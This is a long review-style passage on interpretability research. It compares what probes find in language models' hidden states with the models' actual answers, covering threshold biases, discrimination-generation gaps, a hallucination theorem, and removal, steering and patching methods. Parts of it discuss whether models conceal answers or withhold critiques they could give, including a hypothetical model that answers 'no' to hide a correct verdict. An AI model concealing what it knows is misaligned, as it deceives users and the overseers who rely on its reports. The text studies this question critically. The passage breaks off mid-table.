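Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A rule computes how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. If a very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, the score is |−2| − |0| = 2, so the right answer is yes. A dehumidifier that removes 3 gets |−2| − |−5| = −3. The researchers then fit a curve to each model's answers:

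P(yes) = sigmoid(a(s − τ))

Here s is the score, a is the model's sensitivity, and τ is its criterion, the score at which the model becomes more likely to say yes than no. The correct criterion is close to zero. With reasoning switched off, the researchers could reliably estimate the criterion for 21 models, and 18 of them said yes too rarely.

Within a model family, larger models tended to have a criterion nearer zero, partly because τ shrinks as sensitivity rises. But two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so size alone doesn't determine the criterion.

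Dong and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. This separates a tendency not to recommend the tool from a preference for the word "No". In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent tendency not to recommend the tool. In the other 12, the tendency remained after accounting for that preference.

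The experiments also address cause, because the researchers deliberately moved the criterion. They shifted a model's hidden states towards "yes", then trained an unshifted copy to imitate the result. In four models, this moved the criterion towards yes without a significant change in sensitivity. On benchmarks with a fixed answer token, adding a constant to that token's score worked as well as shifting the hidden states in 19 of 20 comparisons. The results show that a model's readiness to say yes can change separately from its ability to tell the cases apart, although the models' task was to decide whether to act, not whether a statement was true.

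The direction of the bias varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no, including models trained to reason. It also cites Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which found a lean towards "No" in English over 37,975 variations of survey-style questions. People tend to agree instead. A tendency to please the user therefore can't explain all of these biases.

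### Rankings that come out backwards

A shifted threshold can reduce a model's accuracy to chance, but it can't make the underlying ranking worse than chance. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) argues from this that threshold offsets are not the whole explanation. Some of the reversals it reports involve the ordinary words "True" and "False", unlike the reversals with arbitrary letters.

The clearest case involves sentences like "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes perfectly separated the true sentences from the false ones in six base models, which have had no instruction training. The output margins of two of these models separated them much less well. Their AUROCs, converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scale, were about 0.71 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.27 for Apertus 1.5 8B. Both models also answered "False" almost every time, so both had an offset. Removing it would not have helped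 Apertus, because that model tended to score "True" higher for false sentences than for true ones.

Laubrock's data suggest a reason for the wrong answers. When he trained a probe on plain sentences and applied it to the negated ones, it also ranked false sentences above true ones in both models. The models seem to have had a prominent feature for whether a city and a country belong together, which was unaffected by the word "not". Their answers may have followed this feature, although Laubrock did not check that sentence by sentence. If they did, the models answered wrongly because they relied on something that usually coincides with truth, much as a badly trained probe does.

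The fault in these models was probably not at the last step either. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, raised both AUROCs to at least 0.99. To find where the improvement came from, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the base ones. In OLMo 2, copying only the states for the words of the sentence, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82% of the improvement. The later layers were still the base model's, so they could produce good answers once they received the sentence in a suitable form. In Apertus, the same kind of copying produced at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from the words after the sentence.

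The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, however, ranked the negated sentences perfectly. So even for one simple kind of question, models differ in where a correct answer gets lost.

### What else the output scores retain

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. They tested how much information the logits for tokens other than "yes" and "no" retain by training probes to recover details such as the object's colour from them.

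In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on the hidden states identified the colour 85% of the time, compared with 12% by guessing. Accuracy was 14% when the probes used only the top two logits, but 84% when they used roughly as many logits as the model has layers, between 30 and 40. Many of these details were still present even when the question hadn't mentioned them.

The logits are a fixed linear function of the final hidden state, and there are far more of them than numbers in that state, so together they can preserve nearly everything in it. A classifier trained on dozens of logits is therefore much like any other probe, and its success does not show that the model was close to stating the answer the classifier finds. The yes-no margin is stronger evidence because it directly decides the model's answer and can be read without training a classifier.

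The threshold is harder to isolate in multiple-choice questions because they have more than one margin. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with those of probes trained to pick the correct option. The probes were about 20 points more accurate than the models on a test of common misconceptions, but had almost no advantage on science and most other knowledge tests.

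Llama's largest gap, 29.3 points, was on questions about age stereotypes. In about half of the questions from the benchmark's age and religion sets, the correct option is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose this option only 13 to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38 to 51% of the time. Part of the gap therefore looks like a tendency to score this option too low, which a probe trained on labelled answers would learn to correct. Park and colleagues suggest that the model prefers to give a definite answer. They attribute the gap more generally to misalignment between the directions that predict the correct option and those that predict the model's choice, which become nearly perpendicular in later layers. Comparing the probes with option scores corrected for such preferences would show how much of the gap remains for misalignment to explain.

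### When the model writes its own answer

Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusion instead of judging one, which is closer to the method of many earlier studies. They then compared probes with a simple classifier that used only ten features of the visible text, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

When answers were labelled by keyword matching, the simple classifier scored 0.870 on unfamiliar arguments and the probes scored 0.856. The classifier's lead grew when two language models graded the answers more carefully. For the 4B model, the classifier scored 0.947 under the strict standard, against 0.818 for the probe. Adding the hidden states to the text features brought no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the problem was visible in the text.

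Another problem was that keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while careful grading accepted only 5.5%. Keyword matching depends on surface features of the text, so a probe that detected only those features could predict the labels well and appear to have found hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues conclude that an experiment of this kind can't establish that the hidden states contained anything useful, but they don't conclude that the states contained nothing useful.

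This criticism applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because their probe did better than classifiers that saw only the words. A constant offset can't explain the gap they found either, because it leaves the order of the scores, and so K, unchanged. It also doesn't explain why a model fails to come up with a name in a thousand attempts, since moving a threshold can only correct the verdict on an answer that somebody has already supplied.

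## Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

People who can't recall an actor's name can often pick it out from a list. A language model may be in a similar position when it fails to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts but a probe ranks that answer first, because the model had to find the answer and the probe only had to judge it. The difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them is called the discrimination-generation gap. A model with a large gap can react differently to the right answer when somebody supplies it, even if it had no answer to hide when it got the question wrong.

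### Why good judgment does not guarantee a good answer

Suppose a judge, which could be a probe or the model itself, compares the right answer with one wrong answer and prefers the right one 95% of the time. To pick the right answer from n candidates, the judge has to prefer it to all n − 1 wrong ones. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of this is:

P(right answer comes first) = 0.95^(n − 1)

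With four candidates, the exponent is 3 and the chance is 86%, but with a hundred candidates the exponent is 99 and the chance falls to 0.6%. A judge that does very well on pairs would then rarely find the answer in a long list.

In practice the comparisons are not independent, because the right answer's score affects all of them. It beats nearly every rival if the judge scores it high and loses to many if the judge scores it low. We can model this simply by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 2.33 standard deviations apart. The right answer still wins 95% of single comparisons, but it comes first much more often than it would if the comparisons were independent. In the extreme case, the right answer beats every rival on 95% of questions and none on the rest.

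| Candidates | Independent comparisons | Bell-curve scores | All-or-nothing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 44% | 95% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 19% | 95% |

Dependence can also make the result worse than the formula predicts. If the judge ranks five of the 99 wrong answers above the right one on every question, because they make the same kind of tempting mistake, it still gets about 95% of comparisons right but never puts the right answer first. So an average score on pairs is compatible with almost any success rate at finding the answer. The probe built by Gekhman and colleagues picked a correct answer for only about half of the questions where the samples contained one.

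All of this assumes that the model is given a list of possible answers. A model that writes its own answer has no list and must get from the question to the right first token. Seeing the answer may let it make the connection another way. For example, a model asked who wrote an obscure novel might fail to get from the title to the author, but the author's name might bring up a set of titles that includes the novel. The model would then have a real ability to recognise the answer, but could use it only once it was given the name.

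### Generating, judging and criticising

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured the gap by training the same models to answer a question, say whether an answer has a flaw, and describe the flaw. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. They also used artificial tasks whose answers a program can check. In one of these, 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. With nine variables there are 512 possible settings, but checking one only requires reading through the conditions.

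A percentage for writing good summaries is not comparable with a percentage for judging them, so Saunders and colleagues put all three abilities on one scale:

- **Generation** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and its own yes-or-no judgment decides which to keep.
- **Critique** is the average quality when the model criticises both answers, people or a program check the criticisms, and the answer with the less serious valid flaw wins.

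If the model's judgments were no better than chance, its discrimination score would equal its generation score. As with Gekhman and colleagues' K, detecting that a question is hard does not raise the discrimination score.

Models were consistently better at judging answers than at producing them, except on tasks they could not do at all. The researchers in this study used no probe and took the model's judgments from its probabilities of saying "Yes" or "No". The same model could therefore write a flawed answer and, when asked, report that it was flawed. Its criticisms also helped reviewers, who found faults in 78% of its summaries when they could see the criticisms and in 54% when they couldn't, although some of the extra faults were trivial. The model made mistakes that it could recognise, but it was hardly concealing them, because it reported them.

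Saunders and colleagues expect the size of the gap to depend on the problem. They compare it to computer scientists' belief that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. There might be no gap for computing a hash, a short code derived from some data, but a very large one for recovering the data from the hash. They also note that judging an answer is not always easier than producing one, since assessing a plan for solving climate change may require answering economic questions that are as hard as writing the plan.

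Saunders and colleagues worried most about the gap between discrimination and critique. In summarising and in 3-SAT, the models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at explaining what was wrong with it. For summaries, this gap stayed about the same size as the models improved. The researchers conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". If so, people who rely on a model's criticisms could approve work that the model rates as poor.

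The phrase "cannot or do not" covers both inability and withholding, and the experiment does not separate them. Saunders and colleagues also point out that a model might rate a flawed summary correctly without noticing its flaws, by recognising the writer's style and rating the summary poorly because that person's summaries often have flaws. On addition and reading comprehension, critique did better than discrimination. They suspect this is because a program checked the criticisms, which gave the critique method access to the truth.

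### What the theorem about hallucination proves

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a theorem that relates errors in writing answers to errors in judging them. They observe that writing answers is in some sense harder than judging them, because a model that writes only valid answers has implicitly decided which answers are valid. The theorem makes part of this idea precise for base models.

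For each prompt c, there is a set V_c of valid responses and a set E_c of plausible errors. A classifier built from the model's own probabilities calls a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any prompt. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on a mixture that is half valid responses from the training distribution and half errors chosen at random. The theorem states:

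err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the chance that the classifier misjudges a response from the mixture ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own responses exceed the classifier's threshold and how often the valid training responses do.

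A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier misjudges 40% of the mixture, the model must generate errors at least 0.80 − 2/364 − δ of the time, or about 79% when δ is close to zero.

A single prompt shows where the formula comes from. Let m be the share of valid training responses that are below the threshold, and f the share of possible errors that are above it. Since the mixture is half valid responses and half errors, 2·err_iiv = m + f.

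1. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together these errors have a probability of at least f.
2. The model must put a probability of at least m − δ below the threshold, because the training distribution puts m there.
3. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of what lies below the threshold, so the rest must be errors.

Adding the two lots of errors gives the bound.

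The theorem implies that a model that judges badly, by this classifier, also generates badly, but it allows a model to judge well and still generate errors. When err_iiv is zero, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the theorem puts no limit on how often the model is wrong.

A model can judge answers perfectly and still be terrible at generating them. Suppose it gives someone's true birthday a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date gets 0.272%, just under the threshold of 1/364, or 0.275%. The classifier therefore accepts only the true date, but the model gives a wrong date 99 times in 100.

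This example requires extreme miscalibration. If we leave out "I don't know", all valid training responses exceed the threshold but only 1% of the model's responses do, so δ is 0.99. In general, if the classifier is perfect, the error rate can't exceed δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, so a well-calibrated base model could not have this kind of gap. Later training can disturb the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's calibration is worse after reinforcement learning. The theorem concerns a classifier made from output probabilities, so it sets no limit on the gap between the accuracy of a model's answers and that of a probe that reads its hidden states.

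For multiple-choice questions with one right answer among C options, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

Here opt is the lowest misjudgment rate that any model of the same family could achieve with any threshold. The multiplier is close to 2 when there are many options, 1.5 when there are four and 1 when there are two. So with two options, generating an answer is no longer guaranteed to be harder than judging one.

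Much of the paper attributes errors to ignorance. It predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn instead. In such cases there is no correct answer inside the model for a probe to find, so these errors do not explain why probes sometimes find correct answers when the model's output is wrong.

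### Models that disagree with themselves

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce a measure of whether a model's judgments agree with its own answers. The model answers one prompt, then judges that answer in response to another.

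A model that called every answer correct would always agree with itself, so Li and colleagues randomised which response counted as agreement. In some tasks, they asked the model for both a right and a wrong answer, and it then had to accept the first and reject the second. In others, it had to choose between two options whose order varied. A model that always says "True", like the small Qwen3 model that said YES 1,200 times, would score about 50%.

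| Task | GPT-4's consistency |
|---|---|
| Factual questions | 95.3% |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 94.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% |
| Keeping to a persona despite a conflicting task | 52.0% |
| Changing one number to reach a target | 62.0% |
| Average | 75.8% |

The last task in the table resembles 3-SAT. In one example, the model starts from 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and must change one number on the left to make the total 52. A solver may have to try all four positions before finding that the 4 should become a 1, but anyone can check a proposed solution with two multiplications and an addition. On factual questions, by contrast, GPT-4's responses were nearly always consistent with each other.

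An inconsistency between a model's answer and its judgment of that answer does not show which one is wrong. In the ChatGPT example, the generated answer was right and the judgment was wrong, which is the opposite of what a discrimination-generation gap would predict. ChatGPT freely gave the answer in response to one prompt and rejected it in response to another, so its "False" is poor evidence that it was hiding anything.

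Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the inconsistency. They collected cases where Alpaca-30B agreed with itself, trained it further on only those cases, and repeated the process. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%. Averaged over six tasks, the quality of its answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of its judgments by 6.3%, even though nobody told it which answers were right. This suggests that the model could already produce some better answers, and that its ability to judge helped to select them. Alpaca-30B and the GPT-4 of mid-2023 are now old models, so the exact percentages matter less than how widely they varied between tasks.

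### Models that write better than they judge

West, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Generative AI Paradox* that generative models can produce work that exceeds their ability to understand it. Under their hypothesis, a person who generates as well as a model should understand such work noticeably better than the model does. A model could therefore fit the hypothesis even if it judged better than it wrote, as long as an equally good human writer judged better still.

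Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including summarising, dialogue and common-sense questions. Human raters decided whether the models' own responses were acceptable, and the models also had to select the right response from a list. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one of the models beat people at generating responses and lost to them at selecting. Both models did so on seven of the sets.

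The most striking result came when GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article from four options. It was right 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were about unrelated articles. When the wrong summaries changed a detail or two, its accuracy dropped to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries itself, from altered versions of the article, while the right ones came from a dataset written by people. It may have preferred text in its own style, which would explain a score below chance better than a failure to understand would.

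West and colleagues also asked models questions about text the models had just written, and the models often answered incorrectly. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then said that the story mentioned only one design.

The same paper contains results that point the other way. When GPT-4 had to follow precise rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word and "beach" as the seventh, it was often better at checking whether it had followed them than at following them. For images, the raw scores were also higher for judging. On one set of prompts, the image generator Midjourney produced a suitable picture 62.6% of the time, and a separate model chose the more suitable of two pictures 84.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, though, so these scores do not establish which skill was stronger.

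One likely reason for the mixed results is that tasks differ in how many answers are acceptable. A news article has many good summaries, and a model only has to write one, while a judge may have to notice a single altered name. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so producing it is harder than recognising it. It also matters how hard the wrong options are to reject, as the fall from 100% to 19% shows. Researchers therefore can't assume that recognising an answer is easier than producing it. They have to measure the gap for each task, using wrong answers as tempting as the ones the model actually gives.

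### Which findings the gap can explain

The explanation applies only if the probe was given an answer that the model had to find for itself, and the model had many possible answers to search. Several of the best-known findings meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

| Finding | What the probe could see | What the model had to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, names of spouses, authors and makers | The question and a supplied answer | Any string of text |
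| Liu and colleagues, whether Sting is a police officer | The question and a supplied "yes" or "no" | Yes or no |
| Villuri and colleagues, whether a conclusion follows | The premises and a supplied conclusion | Yes or no |
| Park and colleagues, multiple-choice questions | The question and all the options | The listed options |
| Sun and colleagues, the first digit of a sum | The sum, up to the equals sign | In practice, one of eight digits |

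The gap between recognising and producing an answer is most convincing as an explanation for the results on Gekhman and colleagues' questions, where the model had to come up with a name. It does little to explain the Sting case. The probe judged a supplied answer there, but the model had only two answers to choose from, and a model that can judge a single comparison correctly 95% of the time should also choose correctly 95% of the time. In the logic task, both the model and the probe only had to recognise an answer, and much of the difference between them came from a badly placed threshold.

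If nobody gives the model an answer, the probe can't be detecting recognition of one. Sun and colleagues' probes often found the correct first digit of a sum just before the model wrote a different one, so the hidden state must have held at least partial information about the sum.

Models can still choose the wrong answer when the prompt lists the options and they don't have to search for one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, named two similar scientists in the prompt and gave models a short biography that was broadly compatible with both, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% in the main setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts on their own.

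Their second test used 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option can't work. In a similar example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the training data, such as the one between short distances and walking, outweigh the detail that should decide the question. Their supporting theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are purely behavioural, so they do not show what the models' hidden states contained, but they do show that a model can fail to choose an answer given in the prompt even when it can state the facts that make that answer correct.

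Asking a model whether a supplied answer is correct also removes the need to search for one. If finding the answer were the only problem, the model should accept the right answer when given it. It often does, but Gekhman and colleagues' probe still ranked the supplied answers better than the model's own verdicts did. The discrimination-generation gap can explain why a model's stated judgments differ from the answers it writes, but not why they differ from the probe's rankings.

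### Why a gap does not rule out concealment

A model that can't produce an answer isn't concealing it, but once somebody supplies the answer, the model can conceal whether it recognises it as correct. Suppose a model could never have named Volvo Buses as the maker of the B58, but registers the answer as correct when a user suggests it. The model no longer has to find the name and can simply reply "yes" or "no". If it says "no" because the suggestion is correct, it is concealing its verdict, even though its earlier failure to name the company was genuine.

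A model that can't put a flaw into words and one that has learned not to report flaws would both be better at discrimination than at critique on Saunders and colleagues' scale, so the gap doesn't show which kind of model produced it. A large gap may even make withholding harder to notice, because one more failure looks normal on a task where models usually fail to produce the answer.

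## Correct information that is present but not used

When the model in Sun and colleagues' experiment got a sum wrong, its hidden state often held at least part of the right result. The model may have made these errors because its later layers didn't use that information to calculate the answer.

If the correct answer had no effect on the model's output, the model wasn't concealing it, because steering away from the answer would have been an effect. An effect on the output wouldn't be enough to show concealment, since it could also come from honest use of the answer or a later mistake.

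### Why a network carries information it does not use

Each layer of a transformer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, a is what attention contributes and m is what the layer's small neural network contributes, then:

h leaving the layer = h + a + m

The vector at the last layer is therefore the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added. What layer 5 added stays in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between removes it by adding its opposite, and training encourages this removal only if the leftover information makes the model's predictions worse. Earlier tokens also keep their own vectors, so the same fact can be present in several places.

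A single vector can also carry conflicting signals. Park and colleagues trained one probe to identify the correct option in a multiple-choice question and another to identify the option the model was about to choose. Both probes could use the same hidden states, and the second was often more than 90% accurate.

Information may also be in the wrong place when the model needs it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning identified the final answer 18.2% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 85.7% one token before the answer and 38.9% two tokens after it. The model may have to copy an answer from the position where it is readable to the position where it is needed, and attention can copy the wrong information.

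### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to measure whether a model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and seeing what happens to the model's behaviour. A typical removal test has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and scale its weights w to length 1.
2. Subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along w: h′ = h − (w·h)w.
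3. Train a new probe on the altered states. If it still finds the property, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered states. Compare its output with the normal output, and with the output after removing equally many random directions.

After step 2, w·h′ is zero, so the original probe can no longer detect the property. Elazar and colleagues applied their method to BERT, an older language model, and found no correlation between how well a conventional probe detected a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

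If removing the property changes the answers and removing random directions doesn't, something along the removed directions affects the output, but it may not be the property itself. A direction that separates right from wrong capitals might also encode that the question is about geography, and the model could fail because it lost that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that requires removal to be complete, so that none of the property remains, and selective, so that other information survives.

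A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the property or may have another copy of it. If an experimenter erases "Paris" from the last token at layer 10 but leaves it in the vector for "France", attention at layer 11 can copy it back. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model did not use the answer. Removing the property at every token and in several layers makes this mistake less likely, but it also does more damage to the model's other computations.

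### Adding a direction

Steering pushes the hidden state along a direction instead of erasing it:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is usually the difference between two average states, such as those for true and for false statements, and α sets the strength of the push. If the answers change as expected, the later layers respond to d, but they may not normally rely on it. With a large α, the hidden state can end up far from any state the model produces by itself, and the later layers may respond in ways that play no part in ordinary processing. Marks and Tegmark's direction from likely to unlikely text changed a model's true-or-false answers even though it was a poor guide to truth.

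Steering can also correct a model's answers without adding any information about the particular question. If it makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to every question, it can correct wrong "no" answers, but it can also make correct "no" answers wrong. A useful steering experiment therefore counts both the answers it corrects and those it makes wrong, and compares the result with steering by a random vector of the same size.

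### Swapping states between runs

The third test, often called activation patching, needs two runs of the same model. In the clean run the model gives the right answer, and in the corrupt run a change to the prompt makes it give a wrong one. The experimenter saves a hidden state, or one component's contribution to it, from the clean run. They write it over the corresponding state in the corrupt run, let the remaining layers continue and measure how much of the difference between the runs this removes:

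restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

Here m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and its rival. A restoration of 1 means the swapped state was enough to restore the whole margin, and 0 means it had no effect.

An advantage of swapping is that the model really produced the inserted state. But the swap carries over everything in that state, so it can supply an answer to a run that never had one. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, researchers asked a model each question twice, once with written reasoning and once with only a direct answer. They copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of the direct prompt and recorded which ones produced the correct answer. About 17% did for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

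For each question, they then subtracted half the average failed state from the average successful state, and turned the direct prompt's hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Llama's average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%.

These gains don't show that the model already had the answers when it responded directly. The researchers used each question's correct answer to decide which states counted as successful, then tested the resulting direction on the same question. When a question has only two possible answers and there are a couple of hundred states to try, some will probably produce the right word by chance. Luck is a much weaker explanation for the gains on arithmetic, but there the state probably brings in work that the model did while reasoning. When the researchers averaged the directions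 over a task, so that they were no longer specific to one question, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than without the added direction.

### A value lost among repetitions

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* studies a simple task in which the prompt states the answer. The prompt assigns a word to one key, such as KEY1 = [apple], and later assigns another word to a second key, such as KEY2 = [banana], with filler text after each assignment. The model must then give the word assigned to KEY1. In the version used for the main results, the filler repeats the competing word twelve times.

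Qwen2.5-3B was right on 99.9% of trials with 128 tokens of this filler, 10.7% with 256, and 0.3% with 512. The paper divides the errors into two kinds. In a gating error, the model's top token isn't one of the roughly 50 candidate words. In a binding error, the top token is a candidate, but the wrong one. Most of the errors with this filler were binding errors.

The researchers trained a probe on the final layer to predict the right word and tested it on binding errors. In a second task, the model saw three words assigned in turn to the same key and had to give the first.

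| Task | Filler tokens | Model correct | Probe correct on binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key, three words | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, three words | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9% is the best of the four results, all of which come from one small model. Guessing among all 50 words would be right 2% of the time, but a probe could do much better by detecting only which words had appeared in the prompt and picking one at random. It would be right about half the time with two keys and about a third of the time with three. By this stricter comparison, only the first result is good evidence that the hidden state still recorded which word belonged to which key.

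A model that always repeats the competing word will have an accuracy of zero, below the 2% expected from guessing, because the competing word always differs from the right one. An accuracy of zero therefore doesn't show that the model is deliberately avoiding the right word.

The paper defines "present but not used" in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let V be the right word, H the final hidden state and Y the candidate that the model prefers. Then:

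routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

The model calculates Y from H, so Y can't reveal more about V than H does, and the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate the information in the output from its error rate ε with Fano's inequality, for M equally likely words:

I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − E(ε) − ε ln(M − 1), where E(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

Fully identifying one of 50 words takes 3.91 units of information. In the first condition, the model's preferred candidate was right 25.5% of the time, which implies at least 0.45 units. Putting the probe's 73.9% into the same formula gives 2.32 units, but the paper treats this only as an illustration because the probe's score covers only error trials. Information is "used" in this sense if the output reveals the right word. This doesn't show whether changing the information would change the output, so the paper needs its interventions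 to establish that.

To locate the failure, the researchers swapped components between runs with random filler and runs whose filler repeated the competitor. In three model families, the margin moved towards the right word when they took the contribution of certain late attention layers from the random-filler run. The largest restorations were 0.18 in Qwen, 0.23 in Llama and 0.36 in Gemma. This fits the idea that repeating the competitor makes attention retrieve the wrong word, or retrieve the right one too weakly.

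The paper also concludes that the small neural networks in late layers corrupt the answer, but its evidence for this is less convincing. If the last of these networks had been spoiling the answer specifically in the corrupt run, replacing its contribution with the one from the clean run should have helped. Instead, the replacement made the answer worse in Qwen (a restoration of −0.20) and Gemma (−0.19). It helped slightly in Llama.

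A removal test on Gemma is easier to interpret. Disabling one small part of attention in layer 25 raised the right word's margin by 0.51, so that part had been lowering the margin. Disabling another in layer 22 lowered the margin by 0.32. The model therefore contained components with opposite effects on the right word's margin, and its answer depended on which had more influence.

When the researchers also restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, Qwen's correct answers with 1,024 tokens of filler rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. This changes the prompt, so it doesn't prove that the model could have used the copy it already had. But the model gives the correct word when a reminder is nearby and fails to when distance and repetition favour the competing word. We would not expect this pattern from a process that hid the word because it was correct.

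### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

Even when a probe finds a real feature, most of what it reads may have little effect on the output. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they instructed to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of features:

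h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's strength in the current state. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each direction lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how much the model's True–False margin changed when the feature's strength changed slightly. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although less than one would be expected by chance.

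They then removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists reversed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. In every condition the model still answered "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't simply broken it.

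The rate for the shared features is high partly because the researchers selected them for their influence on the output. The result for the probe-only features is more informative. Removing them shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed fewer than half as many answers, so a large change in the probe's measure of "truth" came with little change in behaviour.

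The difference was smaller (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones) when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Probe-only features always had a larger effect than random ones, so the model did use them to some extent.

Removing shared features changed some of the model's answers, but it did not make the model more honest or uncover true answers that it had been withholding. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not rise above its original 40%.

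### Strong signals with little effect

Larger gaps between a probe's results and a model's behaviour appear in more realistic tasks. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent action. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the hazards (45.1%). Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

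AUROC and a detection rate are different measures, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. Much of the gap also came from the scoring, which searched the replies for fixed keywords and missed those that recommended urgent action in other words. A better keyword system raised the detection rate to 72.9% and cut the number of missed hazards from 79 to about 39.

The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that detected only whether a case was invented or real would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better, but it already scored 0.954 at layer 3 of 28, where it would be less surprising to find differences in writing style than a medical judgment.

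The researchers then tried to use the internal signal to improve replies. Some of their experiments used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through thousands of labelled medical concepts.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
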